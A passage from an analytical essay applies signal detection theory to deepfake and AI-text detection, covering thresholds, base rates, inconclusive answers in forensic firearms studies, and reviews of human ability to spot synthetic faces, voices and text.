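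6. Count every non-answer. This includes "inconclusive" and "not sure", files that a detector rejects as too short or too blurred, and items that the researchers removed before scoring. Readers can then recalculate the error rates under a different rule.

7. Put a date on every result, and name the versions of the generator and detector. Jonakait was still relying on tests from the 1970s in 1991 because nobody had repeated them on the same scale, and growing fingerprint databases have since made close non-matches more common. Generators change much faster than either.

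## Turning scores into verdicts: thresholds, "inconclusive" answers and base rates

A detection study can measure how well a judge tells synthetic items from authentic ones, but someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough to call an item synthetic. A newsroom, a school and a social network could have good reasons to set different thresholds for the same detector.

### Where the threshold should go

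The best threshold depends on the base rate and on how costly a false alarm is compared with a miss. To see why, take a single clip and the evidence it produces. The likelihood ratio is the number of times more often synthetic clips produce that evidence than authentic clips do. At the judge's cut-off, this ratio is β. If *b* is the base rate, then

odds that the clip is synthetic = *b* / (1 − *b*) × likelihood ratio

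Answering "synthetic" has the lower expected cost when these odds are greater than the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. Rearranging gives the cut-off for the likelihood ratio:

β = (1 − *b*) / *b* × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

In words, the cut-off is the odds that an item is authentic, times the relative cost of a false alarm. Since ln β = c × d′ for bell curves of equal width, the ideal criterion is

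c = ln β / d′

Suppose a detector has a d′ of 3, 2% of clips are synthetic and the two errors are equally serious. Then β is 49 and c is ln(49) / 3, or about 1.3. At that threshold the detector catches about 58% of the synthetic clips and flags about 0.3% of the authentic ones.

The detector misses 42% of the fakes, but it makes only 109 errors in 10,000 clips (84 misses and 25 false alarms). With a neutral threshold (c = 0), it would miss only 13 fakes but wrongly flag 655 authentic clips, for a total of 668 errors. Someone who answered "authentic" every time without looking at the clips would make only 200.

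The ideal threshold moves a long way when the costs change:

| Costs, with d′ = 3 and 2% synthetic | β | c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A miss is 49 times as costly as a false alarm | 1 | 0 | 93% | 6.7% |
| A miss is 10 times as costly | 4.9 | 0.53 | 83% | 2.1% |
| Equal costs | 49 | 1.30 | 58% | 0.3% |
| A false alarm is 10 times as costly as a miss | 490 | 2.06 | 29% | 0.02% |

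So leaning toward one answer is not in itself a fault. A c of 0 is ideal when the two kinds of item are equally common and the two errors are equally serious. Otherwise it is ideal only if the two imbalances cancel out, as they do in the top row.

Because the formula divides by d′, the ideal c is more extreme for weaker judges. If 2% of clips are synthetic and both kinds of error are equally serious, a viewer with a d′ of 1 has an ideal c of 3.9. That viewer would catch about one fake in 3,000, so in practice they should always answer "authentic".

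When Josephs and colleagues made only 20% of their clips deepfakes, participants leaned toward answering "authentic", but less than an ideal observer would. They had a d′ of 1.19 and a c of +0.48, while the ideal c would have been about 1.16 if misses and false alarms were equally bad. They were right about 78% of the time, slightly less than the 80% they would have scored by calling everything authentic. Perhaps they adjusted too little to the rarity of deepfakes. But their criterion would also have been about right if they thought a miss was a little over twice as bad as a false alarm. We can't tell from the data which explanation is correct, so a researcher has to specify how bad each kind of error is before calling a judge's bias a mistake.

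### What a flag means

Someone who receives a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right. That probability is the precision, which medical researchers call the positive predictive value:

share of flags that are right = *b* × *H* / (*b* × *H* + (1 − *b*) × *F*)

where *H* is the hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate. For a detector with 95% hits and 1% false alarms, 100,000 items would give these results:

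| Base rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47,500 | 500 | 99% |
| 20% | 19,000 | 800 | 96% |
| 2% | 1,900 | 980 | 66% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |

The detector is equally good in every row. In a balanced test, almost all its flags are right, but when one item in a thousand is synthetic, more than nine in ten of its flags are wrong. Even that base rate is about twice the share of AI-generated faces that Ricker and colleagues found among Twitter profile pictures.

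The likelihood ratio separates the detector's contribution from that of the base rate. For a flag, it is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 95% / 1% = 95. A flag multiplies the odds that an item is synthetic by 95, whatever those odds were before. At a base rate of 2%, the odds rise from 1:49 to 95:49, a 66% probability that the flagged item is synthetic. At 0.1%, they rise from 1:999 to 95:999, a probability of about 9%. A vendor can measure the likelihood ratio in a laboratory, but can't promise that 99% of its flags are right without naming a base rate.

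A flag's likelihood ratio is an average over every score above the threshold, so it overstates the evidence for items that only just crossed it. Flags from the detector with a d′ of 3 and a c of 1.3 have a likelihood ratio of about 225, and at a 2% base rate about 82% of them are right. But a clip exactly at the threshold has a likelihood ratio of 49, so at that base rate it is equally likely to be synthetic or authentic. Someone about to act on a flag should therefore also ask for the score.

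A second detector can help a lot if its errors are independent of the first one's. At a 0.1% base rate, one flag with a likelihood ratio of 95 would raise the probability that an item is synthetic to 9%, and a second such flag would raise it to 90%. If the two detectors tend to make the same mistakes, the second flag adds much less.

### Small shifts in the threshold

A likelihood ratio measured in a study applies in practice only if the threshold stays the same. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, calculated how much a shift matters for fingerprint examiners. He fitted two bell curves of different widths to the results of the FBI black-box study, with one threshold for declaring a match and a lower one for excluding it. Anything between the two thresholds was "inconclusive".

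The threshold for a match was 2.97 standard deviations above the average for prints from different fingers, which gives a reported match a likelihood ratio of about 500. Lowering the threshold by about a quarter of a standard deviation, to 2.75, cuts the ratio to about 250, and lowering it to 2.0 cuts it to about 39. The ratio falls this fast because a lower threshold adds relatively few true matches but multiplies the false ones, which were very rare. Similarly, lowering the threshold of the deepfake detector in the earlier example by a quarter of a standard deviation raises hits from 58% to 67% but doubles false alarms, so the likelihood ratio drops from about 225 to about 125.

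An examiner's threshold could easily move that far without anyone noticing, because no written rule fixes it. Thompson is mainly concerned with what he calls task-irrelevant information, such as news that the suspect has confessed. A confession doesn't change how similar the two prints would look if they came from different people, but it may make the examiner more willing to declare a match. The examiner may even be right more often as a result. But jurors who hear about both the match and the confession will treat them as independent evidence, and so count the confession twice.

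The same thing can happen in a newsroom. Suppose a fact-checker flags a clip on weaker visual evidence than usual because it came from an account with a history of posting fakes. If the editor then weighs the flag together with the account's history, that history counts twice. The fact-checker can allow for compression by a messaging app without causing this problem, because compression changes what an authentic clip looks like.

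The formula for the ideal threshold includes the base rate, so it suits a judge who makes the final decision. That judge should use the base rate, but only once. An adviser whose report someone else will combine with other evidence should instead keep to a fixed, published threshold or report the strength of the evidence itself.

Thompson also built a simple model of a court to see which thresholds would serve it best. In the model, an eyewitness identifies 80% of guilty suspects and 30% of innocent ones. The court convicts if the eyewitness and the examiner both identify the suspect. If the eyewitness identifies the suspect but the examiner is inconclusive, it convicts half the time. Correct verdicts score +1, acquitting a guilty person −1 and convicting an innocent one −10. When 10% of suspects were guilty, the strictest threshold for a match that he tried, 3.5 standard deviations, gave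 the best total score. When 90% were guilty, the laxest, 1.75, was best. When half were guilty, the best was 3.0, almost exactly the threshold that examiners in the black-box study had used.

Thompson says these are illustrations, not estimates of real conviction rates. In them, moving from the strictest to the laxest threshold raised an innocent suspect's chance of conviction from 0.6% to 8.1%, whatever share of the other suspects were guilty. Thompson cites the legal scholar E. K. Cheng, who argues that courts should keep this risk acceptably low and convict as many guilty people as they can within that limit, even if another threshold would give a better total.

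Cheng's rule is the courtroom equivalent of reporting a detector's hit rate at a fixed 1% false-alarm rate. A platform that only sends flagged clips to a human reviewer can reasonably minimise the total harm from errors. A university that punishes students has more reason to cap the false-alarm rate, because a student who wrote an essay unaided shouldn't face a greater risk of punishment when more classmates cheat.

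### When it makes sense not to answer

Fingerprint examiners need two thresholds because they can answer "inconclusive". Biedermann, Bozza and colleagues (2019), in *Are Inconclusive Decisions in Forensic Science as Deficient as They Are Said*, use decision theory to argue that this answer can be a sound choice, although critics sometimes treat it as a failure to do the job.

The cost formula shows when a detector should answer "unsure". Suppose a miss and a false alarm each cost 1, and referring a clip to a specialist costs 0.1. The detector should then answer "synthetic" only if the probability that the clip is synthetic is above 90%, "authentic" only if it is below 10%, and "unsure" in between. With a d′ of 3 and 2% synthetic clips, 10,000 clips would produce 35 misses, 2 false alarms and 294 referrals (3% of the clips), for a total cost of about 66. If the detector had to give a definite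 answer every time, it would make about three times as many errors, and the total cost would be 109.

The benefit depends on giving each referral a penalty. Without one, the best-scoring policy would be to answer "unsure" every time. Tests that don't count non-answers impose no such penalty, which is the problem at the centre of a long dispute about firearms evidence.

### Half the answers in a firearms study

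Firearms examiners compare microscopic marks on bullets or cartridge cases to decide whether the same gun fired them. They can answer "identification" (same gun), "elimination" (different guns) or "inconclusive". Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, reanalyse a large study by Monson and colleagues in which 173 examiners compared pairs of bullets. The answers, leaving out bullets that examiners considered unsuitable for comparison, were as follows:

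| | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same gun** | 1,076 | 288 | 41 |
| **Different guns** | 20 | 1,861 | 961 |

Examiners gave inconclusive answers in just over half of all their comparisons. In 2,842 comparisons of bullets from different guns, they wrongly declared an identification 20 times. The false-positive rate is 0.7% if inconclusive answers count as correct, 2.0% if they are left out, and 66% if they count as errors.

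The choice of whether to count inconclusives matters even more for some examiners. Some laboratories, including the FBI's, don't allow an elimination based on fine marks alone unless the examiner has the gun. Luby and Kadane separated out the participants who never made such an elimination. On bullets from different guns, this group's false-positive rate was 0.4% with inconclusives in the denominator and 100% without them, because its only definite answers were its few mistakes.

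Juries are unlikely to discover any of this for themselves. Epstein (2020) served on a Brooklyn jury that convicted two young men in 2009 after an expert linked shell casings to a gun from their car. He recalls that nobody asked a question about the expert's testimony during deliberations.

Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich argued in 2020 that some inconclusive answers are errors. They pointed out that if such answers are never counted as errors, an examiner can get a perfect score by answering "inconclusive" every time. In a firearms study that Epstein describes, 98.3% of answers were inconclusive, so the error rate could not have exceeded 1.7%. Dror and Scurich proposed that a panel of independent experts, or the majority of a study's participants, should decide which pairs contain enough information for a definite answer. Answering "inconclusive" on one of those pairs would then be an error.

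Arkes and Koehler reject this. They argue that two bullets came from either one gun or two, so an examiner who declines to say which has made no claim that could be false. They would therefore leave inconclusive answers out of the error rate. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, applied that rule to a study of handwriting examiners. The examiners had wrongly attributed samples by different people to one writer in 114 of 3,713 decisions, a published false-positive rate of 3.1%. Excluding inconclusive decisions raised the rate to 3.6%. In *Reply to Kukucka* (2022), Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues deny that they had counted inconclusives as correct, since these answers don't raise the true positive or true negative rates either. They had also reported the higher figure among several alternatives.

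That defence holds if the reader sees all the rates, but a court may hear only the lowest. *How to make better forensic decisions* (Albright, 2022) uses signal detection theory to explain a separate problem with leaving inconclusives out. An examiner with two thresholds gives no answer where the curves overlap most. The remaining answers are mostly about easy pairs, so a low error rate on them is weak evidence of the examiner's ability to tell bullets apart. Albright would remove the inconclusive option in studies and have examiners choose one side and rate their confidence, which would also give researchers a proper ROC curve.

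Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas (2020), in *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions*, recalculated the rates from several firearms studies and found that, in some regions, examiners were much more likely to answer "inconclusive" when the bullets or casings came from different guns. The usual figures didn't show this pattern. Answering questions about this work, they add that the imbalance is large in North American studies and small in European ones, which suggests that training and laboratory policy cause much of it. Smith and Wells (2024) found the same imbalance for cartridge cases, and argue that some examiners answered "inconclusive" even though they almost certainly knew that the casings didn't match.

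For court, Hofmann and colleagues recommend predictive probabilities, such as the probability that one gun fired both bullets given that an examiner answered "identification". A jury wants to know this probability, but it is a predictive value, so it depends on the base rate, which researchers choose when they design the study. In the bullet study, 98.2% of identifications were right. With equal numbers of same-gun and different-gun pairs, that share would have been 99.1%, and with 2% same-gun pairs it would have been about 69%. The likelihood ratio would have been about 109 in each case.

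### Can an unanswered question be an error?

The most fundamental objection to Dror and Scurich comes from Biedermann and Kotsoglou (2021), in *Forensic science and the principle of excluded middle*. They accept that examiners could use inconclusive answers to improve their scores, and might then behave differently in casework. But they argue that an error is a mismatch with the truth, which has only two possible states. Letting a majority decide the "right" answer replaces a known fact with an opinion. It also has the absurd result, which other critics had already noticed, that an examiner who correctly identifies the gun is marked wrong if most others answer "inconclusive".

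This seems to me decisive against

 scoring by majority vote, but it leaves the incentive to avoid hard questions untouched.

Luby and Kadane look for a compromise by asking what causes the inconclusive answers. Suppose a quarter of the answers are inconclusive in a test of four items and eight examiners. If two examiners gave all of the inconclusive answers, the cause is those examiners, but if all eight gave them on the same item, the cause is the item. In real data, they measure how much the share of inconclusive answers varies between examiners and between items, and attribute the answers to each in proportion.

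For bullets from different guns, they attribute 74% of the inconclusive answers to the examiners, counting only examiners who made at least some eliminations based on fine marks. The figure is 87% in a model that accounts for examiners seeing different items. For fingerprints from different people, the figures are only 16% and 20%. Counting the examiners' share as failures gives a "failure rate" of 51% for the bullets, compared with a reported error rate of 0.8% for the same group.

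The comparison between the two fields shows that firearms examiners disagree much more about when to answer. The failure rate is harder to interpret because it measures disagreement. If every examiner were equally overcautious about the same bullets, the method would attribute their inconclusive answers to the bullets. Biedermann (2026), in *‘Inconclusives’*, welcomes the attention to patterns but asks how inconclusive answers can be errors in the aggregate if no single one is an error. He also insists that "inconclusive" describes an answer and never an item, though items do differ in difficulty.

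Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, offer the most practical solution. They compare a method that always answers "inconclusive" with one that is always right. Both have an error rate of 0%, so no error rate can adequately summarize performance when there are three possible answers. They recommend publishing the whole table, with two rows for the truth and three columns for the answers, and support calculating a likelihood ratio for each answer. They treat whether the examiner followed the method's rules for when to decline as a separate question for the laboratory. An inconclusive answer can break those rules, and so be inappropriate, without being false.

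In the bullet study, an identification favours one gun with a likelihood ratio of about 109, and an elimination favours two guns with a ratio of about 12. Examiners answered "inconclusive" for 65% of the different-gun pairs and 20% of the same-gun pairs, so that answer also favours two guns, by about 3 to 1. Yet Hofmann and colleagues warn that a lawyer can easily present an inconclusive answer as almost an identification.

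### The three-way ROC

Scurich and John instead treat "inconclusive" as a third kind of evidence as well as a third kind of answer. They first tried to fit the bullet data into the ordinary two-way analysis, but the measure of sensitivity, d′, varied too much with the scoring rule to be much use. It was 3.84 when they left out the inconclusive answers, 3.18 when they merged them with the eliminations, and 1.48 when they merged them with the identifications.

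Their alternative has two thresholds and three bell curves, one each for different-gun, inconclusive and same-gun evidence. Each pair of thresholds gives three rates of correct classification, one for each kind of evidence. Plotting these rates in three dimensions for every pair of thresholds produces a surface instead of a curve. The volume under the surface is the probability that three items, one of each kind, fall in the right order. Guessing gives 1/6, or about 0.17, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

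For the bullets, the volume was 0.52, roughly comparable to an AUC of 0.78. The examiners' threshold for an identification was close to the one that would classify the most items correctly if all three kinds were equally common. Their threshold for an elimination was far too strict. Moving both thresholds to the best positions would raise correct eliminations from 34% to 85% but lower correct "inconclusive" answers from 60% to 24%.

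One row of the data behind these numbers is invented, because no firearms study has included items that its designers classified as inconclusive in advance. The analysis assumes that such items were exactly as common as inconclusive answers. The result therefore illustrates the method and doesn't measure examiners' skill.

Biedermann and Kotsoglou (2024), in *The Unbearable Lightness of Ignoring Axiomatic Principles*, object that the third category, "inconclusive", doesn't exist. A radiologist's scan may show a malignant growth, a benign one or none, but two bullets can't have an "inconclusive" origin. Scurich and John reply with the example of two cartridge cases that one gun fired in succession, one of which has no usable marks. They say that no examiner could link the two, and that the condition of the items is as much an objective fact as their source.

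Both points are correct, but the condition of an item is a measure of difficulty. Researchers can record it and report results for clear and poor items separately, without adding a third possible truth. The conflicting values of d′ do not require a third curve either. They come partly from assuming that the two curves have the same width. Two curves reproduce the bullet data if the three answers are treated as steps on a rating scale and the widths may differ, as in Thompson's model. The same-gun curve is then about 2.5 times as wide as the other, and the AUC is about 0.94. Joining the points with straight lines, which assumes no particular shape, gives an AUC of 0.90. With only two thresholds, a model with two curves of different widths will fit almost any table, so a confidence scale with more steps would be a better test.

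### Detectors that answer "unsure" or "mixed"

Developers of detectors can hide difficult items in the same way. Suppose a detector judges 100 synthetic and 100 authentic items and may answer "unsure":

| | "Synthetic" | "Unsure" | "Authentic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Synthetic items** | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| **Authentic items** | 2 | 18 | 80 |

Its developer could score these answers in three ways:

| Treatment of "unsure" | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ |
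|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 2% | 94% | 3.34 |
| Left out | 86% | 2.4% | 92% | 3.04 |
| Wrong | 60% | 20% | 70% | 1.10 |

None of these rows describes what a user would experience. If a platform takes down only the items the detector calls synthetic, it gets 60% hits and 2% false alarms (d′ = 2.31). If it also takes down the "unsure" items, it gets 90% hits and 20% false alarms (d′ = 2.12). Scoring "unsure" as correct combines the second policy's hit rate with the first policy's false-alarm rate, which no single threshold on this detector achieves. Scoring it as wrong errs in the other direction by combining the worse rate from each policy.

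The full table lets users work out the rates for their own policy. It also gives a likelihood ratio of 30 for "synthetic", about 1.7 for "unsure" and 1/8 for "authentic". If 2% of items are synthetic, an "unsure" answer raises the probability that an item is synthetic only to about 3%, which is far too low to justify treating the answer as a mild accusation.

Some text detectors use "mixed" to mean that a person wrote part of a document and an AI model wrote or edited the rest. Unlike an "unsure" answer, this one can be true or false. Testing it requires documents with a known history, including some that a person drafted and an AI model then rewrote. There are then three real categories, so the three-way ROC is a suitable tool. If the detector answers "mixed" for an essay that a student wrote alone, a school that acts on the label should count that error as a false alarm.

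## Judging claims about people

The broadest evidence for the claim that people detect fakes no better than chance is a meta-analysis by Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, which combined the results of 56 papers with 86,155 participants. They counted AI-written text as a kind of deepfake and concluded that people did not detect fakes significantly better than chance. A preprint of the same work has a blunter title, *As good as chance*.

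| Medium | Pooled accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Accuracy results pooled | Detection rate derived from the odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62.1% | 38.2% to 83.2% | 8 | 45% |
| Images | 53.2% | 42.1% to 64.6% | 18 | 35% |
| Text | 52.0% | 37.4% to 65.9% | 15 | 40% |
| Video | 57.3% | 47.8% to 66.6% | 26 | 40% |
| All media | 55.5% | 48.9% to 62.1% | 67 | 39% |

### Failing to rule out chance

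The overall interval includes both 50% and 62%, so Diel and colleagues could rule out neither guessing nor, for an unbiased observer, a d′ of about 0.6. The interval for audio is so wide that people might be good at telling real from synthetic audio, or might mistake one for the other more often than not. *As good as chance* nevertheless describes performance as "consistently at chance level" in all four media, which eight widely varying audio results can't establish.

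The last column of the table is hard to interpret, although it looks worse for people. Diel and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.64 and convert it to a detection accuracy of 39%, "below chance". This conversion treats 0.64 as simple odds (0.64 / 1.64 = 39%). If 39% is the share of fakes that people caught, it is a hit rate and has no fixed chance level. In a balanced test with 55.5% overall accuracy, a 39% hit rate would imply a false-alarm rate of 28%, a d′ of about 0.3 and a c of +0.43.

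The odds ratio might instead compare the odds of being right about a fake with the odds of being right about an authentic item. The same overall accuracy would then mean about 50% on fakes and 61% on authentic items, which again gives a d′ of about 0.3, but with a smaller c of +0.14. These calculations are only illustrative, because the accuracy and the odds ratio come from partly different sets of results. On both readings, though, people tell fakes from authentic items slightly better than chance and tend to answer "authentic".

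The pooled d′ did not differ significantly from chance. This measure would settle the matter if enough studies had reported it, but at most eight of the meta-analysis's 137 results are values of d′, since 129 are accuracies or odds ratios.

Two years later, in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) pooled 51 experiments on still images of faces, with 13,197 participants. They found an average accuracy of 56.1%, which was above chance. This average is less than a percentage point from the earlier one, but the estimate is precise enough to exclude 50%, so they reached the opposite conclusion. Without bias, 56.1% corresponds to a d′ of 0.31. The claim that people can detect deepfake faces is therefore true on average but of little practical use. Accuracy was also higher for real faces than for deepfakes, so people leaned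 toward answering "authentic".

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of 30 studies, counts how many accuracy estimates are clearly above 50%: all three for voices, three of the seven for images, but only two of the 24 for text. Counting this way treats an inconclusive result from a small study as evidence that people were guessing. A study needs about 270 independent judgements to distinguish an observed accuracy of 56% from 50%, and more than 500 to have a good chance of detecting a true accuracy of 56%. Many of the 22 unclear results for text could therefore come from studies that were too small to detect a modest ability.

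### What an average of different tests can tell us

In *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025) reviewed 40 studies of deepfakes that imitate existing people. They did not pool the results because they judged the studies' designs and measures too different.

In 19 of the studies, participants saw one item at a time and said whether it was fake. In other studies, researchers asked participants to rate authenticity, or asked them, without mentioning deepfakes, whether they had noticed anything about a video. Some researchers asked whether a politician had really said the words in the clip, which a viewer could answer from political knowledge alone. Average accuracy on direct questions ranged from 57.6% to 75.4%, and detection rates on indirect questions ranged from 0% to 83.5%.

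The word "accuracy" has several meanings in this literature. In a 2022 experiment by Matthew Groh and others, a correct answer given with 82% confidence scored 0.82, so someone who was right every time but never more than 82% sure would have averaged at most 82%.

The wide interval in Diel and colleagues suggests that results vary widely. If the 67 accuracy results were independent and counted equally, an interval that wide would imply a standard deviation of about 28 percentage points, and roughly a fifth of the results would lie below 32%. People who guess score about 50% on a balanced test, so some of those low figures are probably hit rates from viewers who tended to answer "authentic".

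Very few of the underlying studies seem to report both error rates in a standard form. Somoray and colleagues' overview of measures cites one study for its false positive and false negative rates, though others give the same information in different words. Their own definition of a false negative changes from a fake that someone accepts to a real photograph that someone calls fake. They recommend reporting results for real and fake items separately, with the full table of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections.

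In one experiment in the review, viewers correctly judged 78.6% of the real videos, 91.3% of the videos with a swapped face and 52.6% of those with altered lip movements. These rates give a d′ of 2.15 for face swaps and 0.86 for altered lips, so an average of the two would not accurately describe how well viewers detected either type.

A pooled average can show roughly how people did on the tests that researchers happened to run. It can't show how people would do on the fakes they meet online, because researchers didn't sample the tests from what people see there, and the choice of images alone can change a score considerably. It also can't separate sensitivity from bias if most of the studies didn't. Diel and colleagues and Stockner and colleagues provide good evidence against the belief that people generally spot fakes easily, but they can't support the much stronger claim that people in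 general have no ability to spot them.

### Individual ability

Studies that measure sensitivity directly have found d′ values from below zero to near 3. In *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked 785 people to judge 30 online posts each. The average d′ was 1.64. An unbiased observer with that d′ would be right 79% of the time on a balanced test, though the paper calls the result "slightly better than random guessing". For social media posts, d′ was 2.83 when they combined text and a picture (92% correct without bias) and 0.87 when they had only text (67%). Participants also leaned toward answering "human".

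Some of this sensitivity may not reflect an ability to recognize AI-generated content. Participants often judged a news item to be human-made because it seemed true, and a social media post because they had seen a similar one before. Many of the human-made items came from existing collections of news and online posts, so general knowledge and memory could raise the score. Participants were also helped by mismatches between text and picture, which a careful forger could avoid.

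Faces from StyleGAN, a family of face generators, have produced some of the lowest detection scores. Chow, McGugin and Gauthier (2025), in *Domain-general object recognition predicts human ability to tell real from AI-generated faces*, cite a 2023 experiment by Miller and others in which the average d′ was −0.49. A negative d′ means that people judge AI faces to be real more often than real faces, so they respond to a difference between the two but misinterpret it. Reporting only that these viewers "failed to detect" the fakes would omit that they had picked up useful information.

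Individual d′ values in that experiment ran from about −2 to 2. Luck can't easily explain a range that wide, because with 50 faces of each kind, an observer with no ability would get a d′ within about 0.5 of zero 95% of the time.

To find out whether such differences are stable, Chow and colleagues built a test of 75 pairs, each with one real face and one StyleGAN face. They gave it to 250 people and retested 100 of them a week later. Some people were consistently better than others. A general ability to tell similar objects apart, which also helps people find nodules in chest X-rays, predicted the scores best, ahead of face recognition, intelligence and experience with AI. Chow and colleagues chose pairs that separated good judges from poor ones, so the test is well suited to comparing people but can't show how well the average person detects AI faces.

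Skill at recognising faces also seems to help people detect AI faces. Dunn, White and colleagues, in *Too good to be true*, compared 36 "super-recognisers", people exceptionally good at recognising faces, with 89 controls. The super-recognisers outperformed a typical sample by 15% and a group of motivated, higher-performing controls by 7%. They seemed to use the fact that AI faces are unusually average, whereas controls did not. This is compatible with Chow and colleagues' result, since people who are good at telling objects apart are often good with faces too.

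Skill with one medium may not carry over to another. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) had the same people judge faces and voices. Participants did better than chance on both, but the study found no evidence of a general ability behind the two scores. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment's design could be responsible. Unreliable tests make correlations look weaker than they are. If each test had a reliability of 0.5 (the correlation between people's scores on two sittings), a true correlation of 0.4 between the abilities would appear as 0.2, and a study would need nearly 200 people to detect it reliably. Even so, an employer shouldn't assume that a good score on faces qualifies someone to screen phone calls.

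Testing people measures their skill better than asking them to rate it. In the experiment by Ivory and colleagues, confidence tracked accuracy for faces but not for voices. The Australian National University's announcement of the work by Dunn and colleagues, *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026), reports that most people believe they can spot AI-generated faces. *Is this real?* found that people distinguished deepfake videos from real ones rather well overall, and that those who scored higher on analytical thinking and internet skills did better.

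### Text and conversation

A conversation gives a judge more evidence than a single paragraph, but people do not necessarily use it. Yan and colleagues found that participants in online groups with undisclosed AI agents detected the agents with a d′ of only 0.12. Participants associated fast or scripted replies with AI, but these impressions were only weakly related to who was an AI agent.

Ratings from the same participants suggest that they noticed some difference between human and AI teammates. On a seven-point scale of how human each teammate seemed, human teammates averaged 5.40 and AI agents 5.10. That difference was statistically clear but was only about 0.18 standard deviations, which is consistent with a d′ of 0.12.

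Warning people in advance may help them detect chatbots. In an experiment in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, women who knew that their conversation partner might be a chatbot had an estimated accuracy of 85%. The chatbots and participants were different, so we can't attribute the whole gap between that result and near-chance performance to the warning. Still, studies with undisclosed AI agents test claims about people who have no reason to be suspicious, while studies with a warning test claims about people who are looking for a machine.

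Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, tested written answers instead of live chat. A total of 3,824 people read short stories about things like deception and misunderstanding, each followed by two answers to the same question, one from a person and one from an AI model. Some participants had to pick the AI answer and others the human one. Their d′ values were as follows:

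| AI model | Task: find the AI answer | Task: find the human answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |

All four values are above chance, though people found GPT-5 much harder to recognise than GPT-4. The two tasks are logically the same, because anyone who knows which answer is human also knows which is not, but with GPT-5, people were almost three times as sensitive when they looked for the AI as when they looked for the human. Perhaps that wording directed their attention to more useful clues. A result can therefore still depend on how the researcher asks the question, even after response bias is separated out.

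A simple statistical model separated GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy, using features that people could also have used, such as punctuation and typing errors. Participants who often used chatbots did better when asked to find GPT-5's answer, but not when asked to find the human one.

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) provide much stronger evidence for expertise in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*. They hired readers to judge 300 non-fiction articles, some written by people and others by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro. Five readers who frequently used AI for writing, but had no special training for the task, misjudged only one article by majority vote, even though some of the AI articles had been paraphrased or otherwise altered to disguise them. The readers relied heavily on characteristic words but also noticed more complex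 patterns.

One error in 300 articles gives an upper 95% confidence bound of about 1.6% on the panel's error rate for similar articles. This bound applies to the majority vote of five readers, not to each reader. If the readers make independent errors, each needs to be right only about 93% of the time for the majority to be wrong about once in 300 articles. If they tend to make the same mistakes, each needs to be more accurate than that. In either case, these readers did far better than chance, but five people are too few to show how well frequent AI users perform in general, or whether using AI made these readers skilled.

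Voting can also help people with weaker skills. In the 2023 study *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes*, individual listeners had an AUC of 0.74, which rose to 0.96 when the researchers averaged many listeners' answers to each clip. The title's claim may therefore be fair for one person on the phone but wrong for a large panel.

### Does training teach discrimination or suspicion?

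Training can appear to improve detection when it hasn't, as research on misinformation shows. *Bad News* and *Go Viral!* are online games that teach players the tricks behind false stories, and several studies had reported that players became better at recognising fake news. In 2023, the psychologists Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five of these studies with ROC curves. Where the true and fake items were comparable, the games hadn't improved players' ability to tell them apart. Players had become more willing to call both true and fake items false.

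Deepfake training carries the same risk, since a lesson full of fakes may just teach people to expect them. Somoray and colleagues describe a study in which a warning label made viewers doubt authentic videos as well as deepfakes. Accuracy was higher in experiments designed to improve detection, at 65.1% in the meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues and 62.2% in the one by Stockner and colleagues. But the 65.1% figure combines training with experiments that gave people help from AI or exaggerated the flaws in videos, and such help may raise accuracy without teaching people anything.

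#### Five minutes of training on faces

Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, measured both sensitivity and bias. Their training took about five minutes. Participants saw StyleGAN3 faces with flaws such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth, then judged ten faces with feedback. Separate groups took the test with and without training:

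| Group | People | Hit rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary viewers, untrained | 61 | 31% | −0.49 | +0.34 |
| Ordinary viewers, trained | 70 | 51% | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 63 | 41% | 0.02 | +0.32 |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 76 | 64% | 0.74 | −0.02 |

Trained ordinary viewers caught 20 percentage points more of the fakes than untrained ones, but their d′ was still near chance. Based on the averages in the table, the change in criterion alone would have raised hits by about 12 points, so more than half of the apparent improvement came from viewers being more willing to say "not real".

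The rest of the gain does seem to come from better discrimination. Gray and colleagues ran a second experiment in which new participants saw a real and a synthetic face side by side and picked the synthetic one. General suspicion can't help with that task. Super-recognisers had a d′ of 0.58 with training and 0.18 without, and ordinary viewers had −0.09 with training and −0.32 without. These gains are in the same direction as those in the first experiment, but a little over half as large. Only the trained super-recognisers did clearly better than chance in either experiment.

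#### Intelligence analysts

In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) trained 32 US government analysts. Each analyst judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute presentation about the flaws of AI images, and then judged 40 more. Half of the images were real and half came from generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. One group saw set A before the training and set B after it, and the other group saw them in the opposite order.

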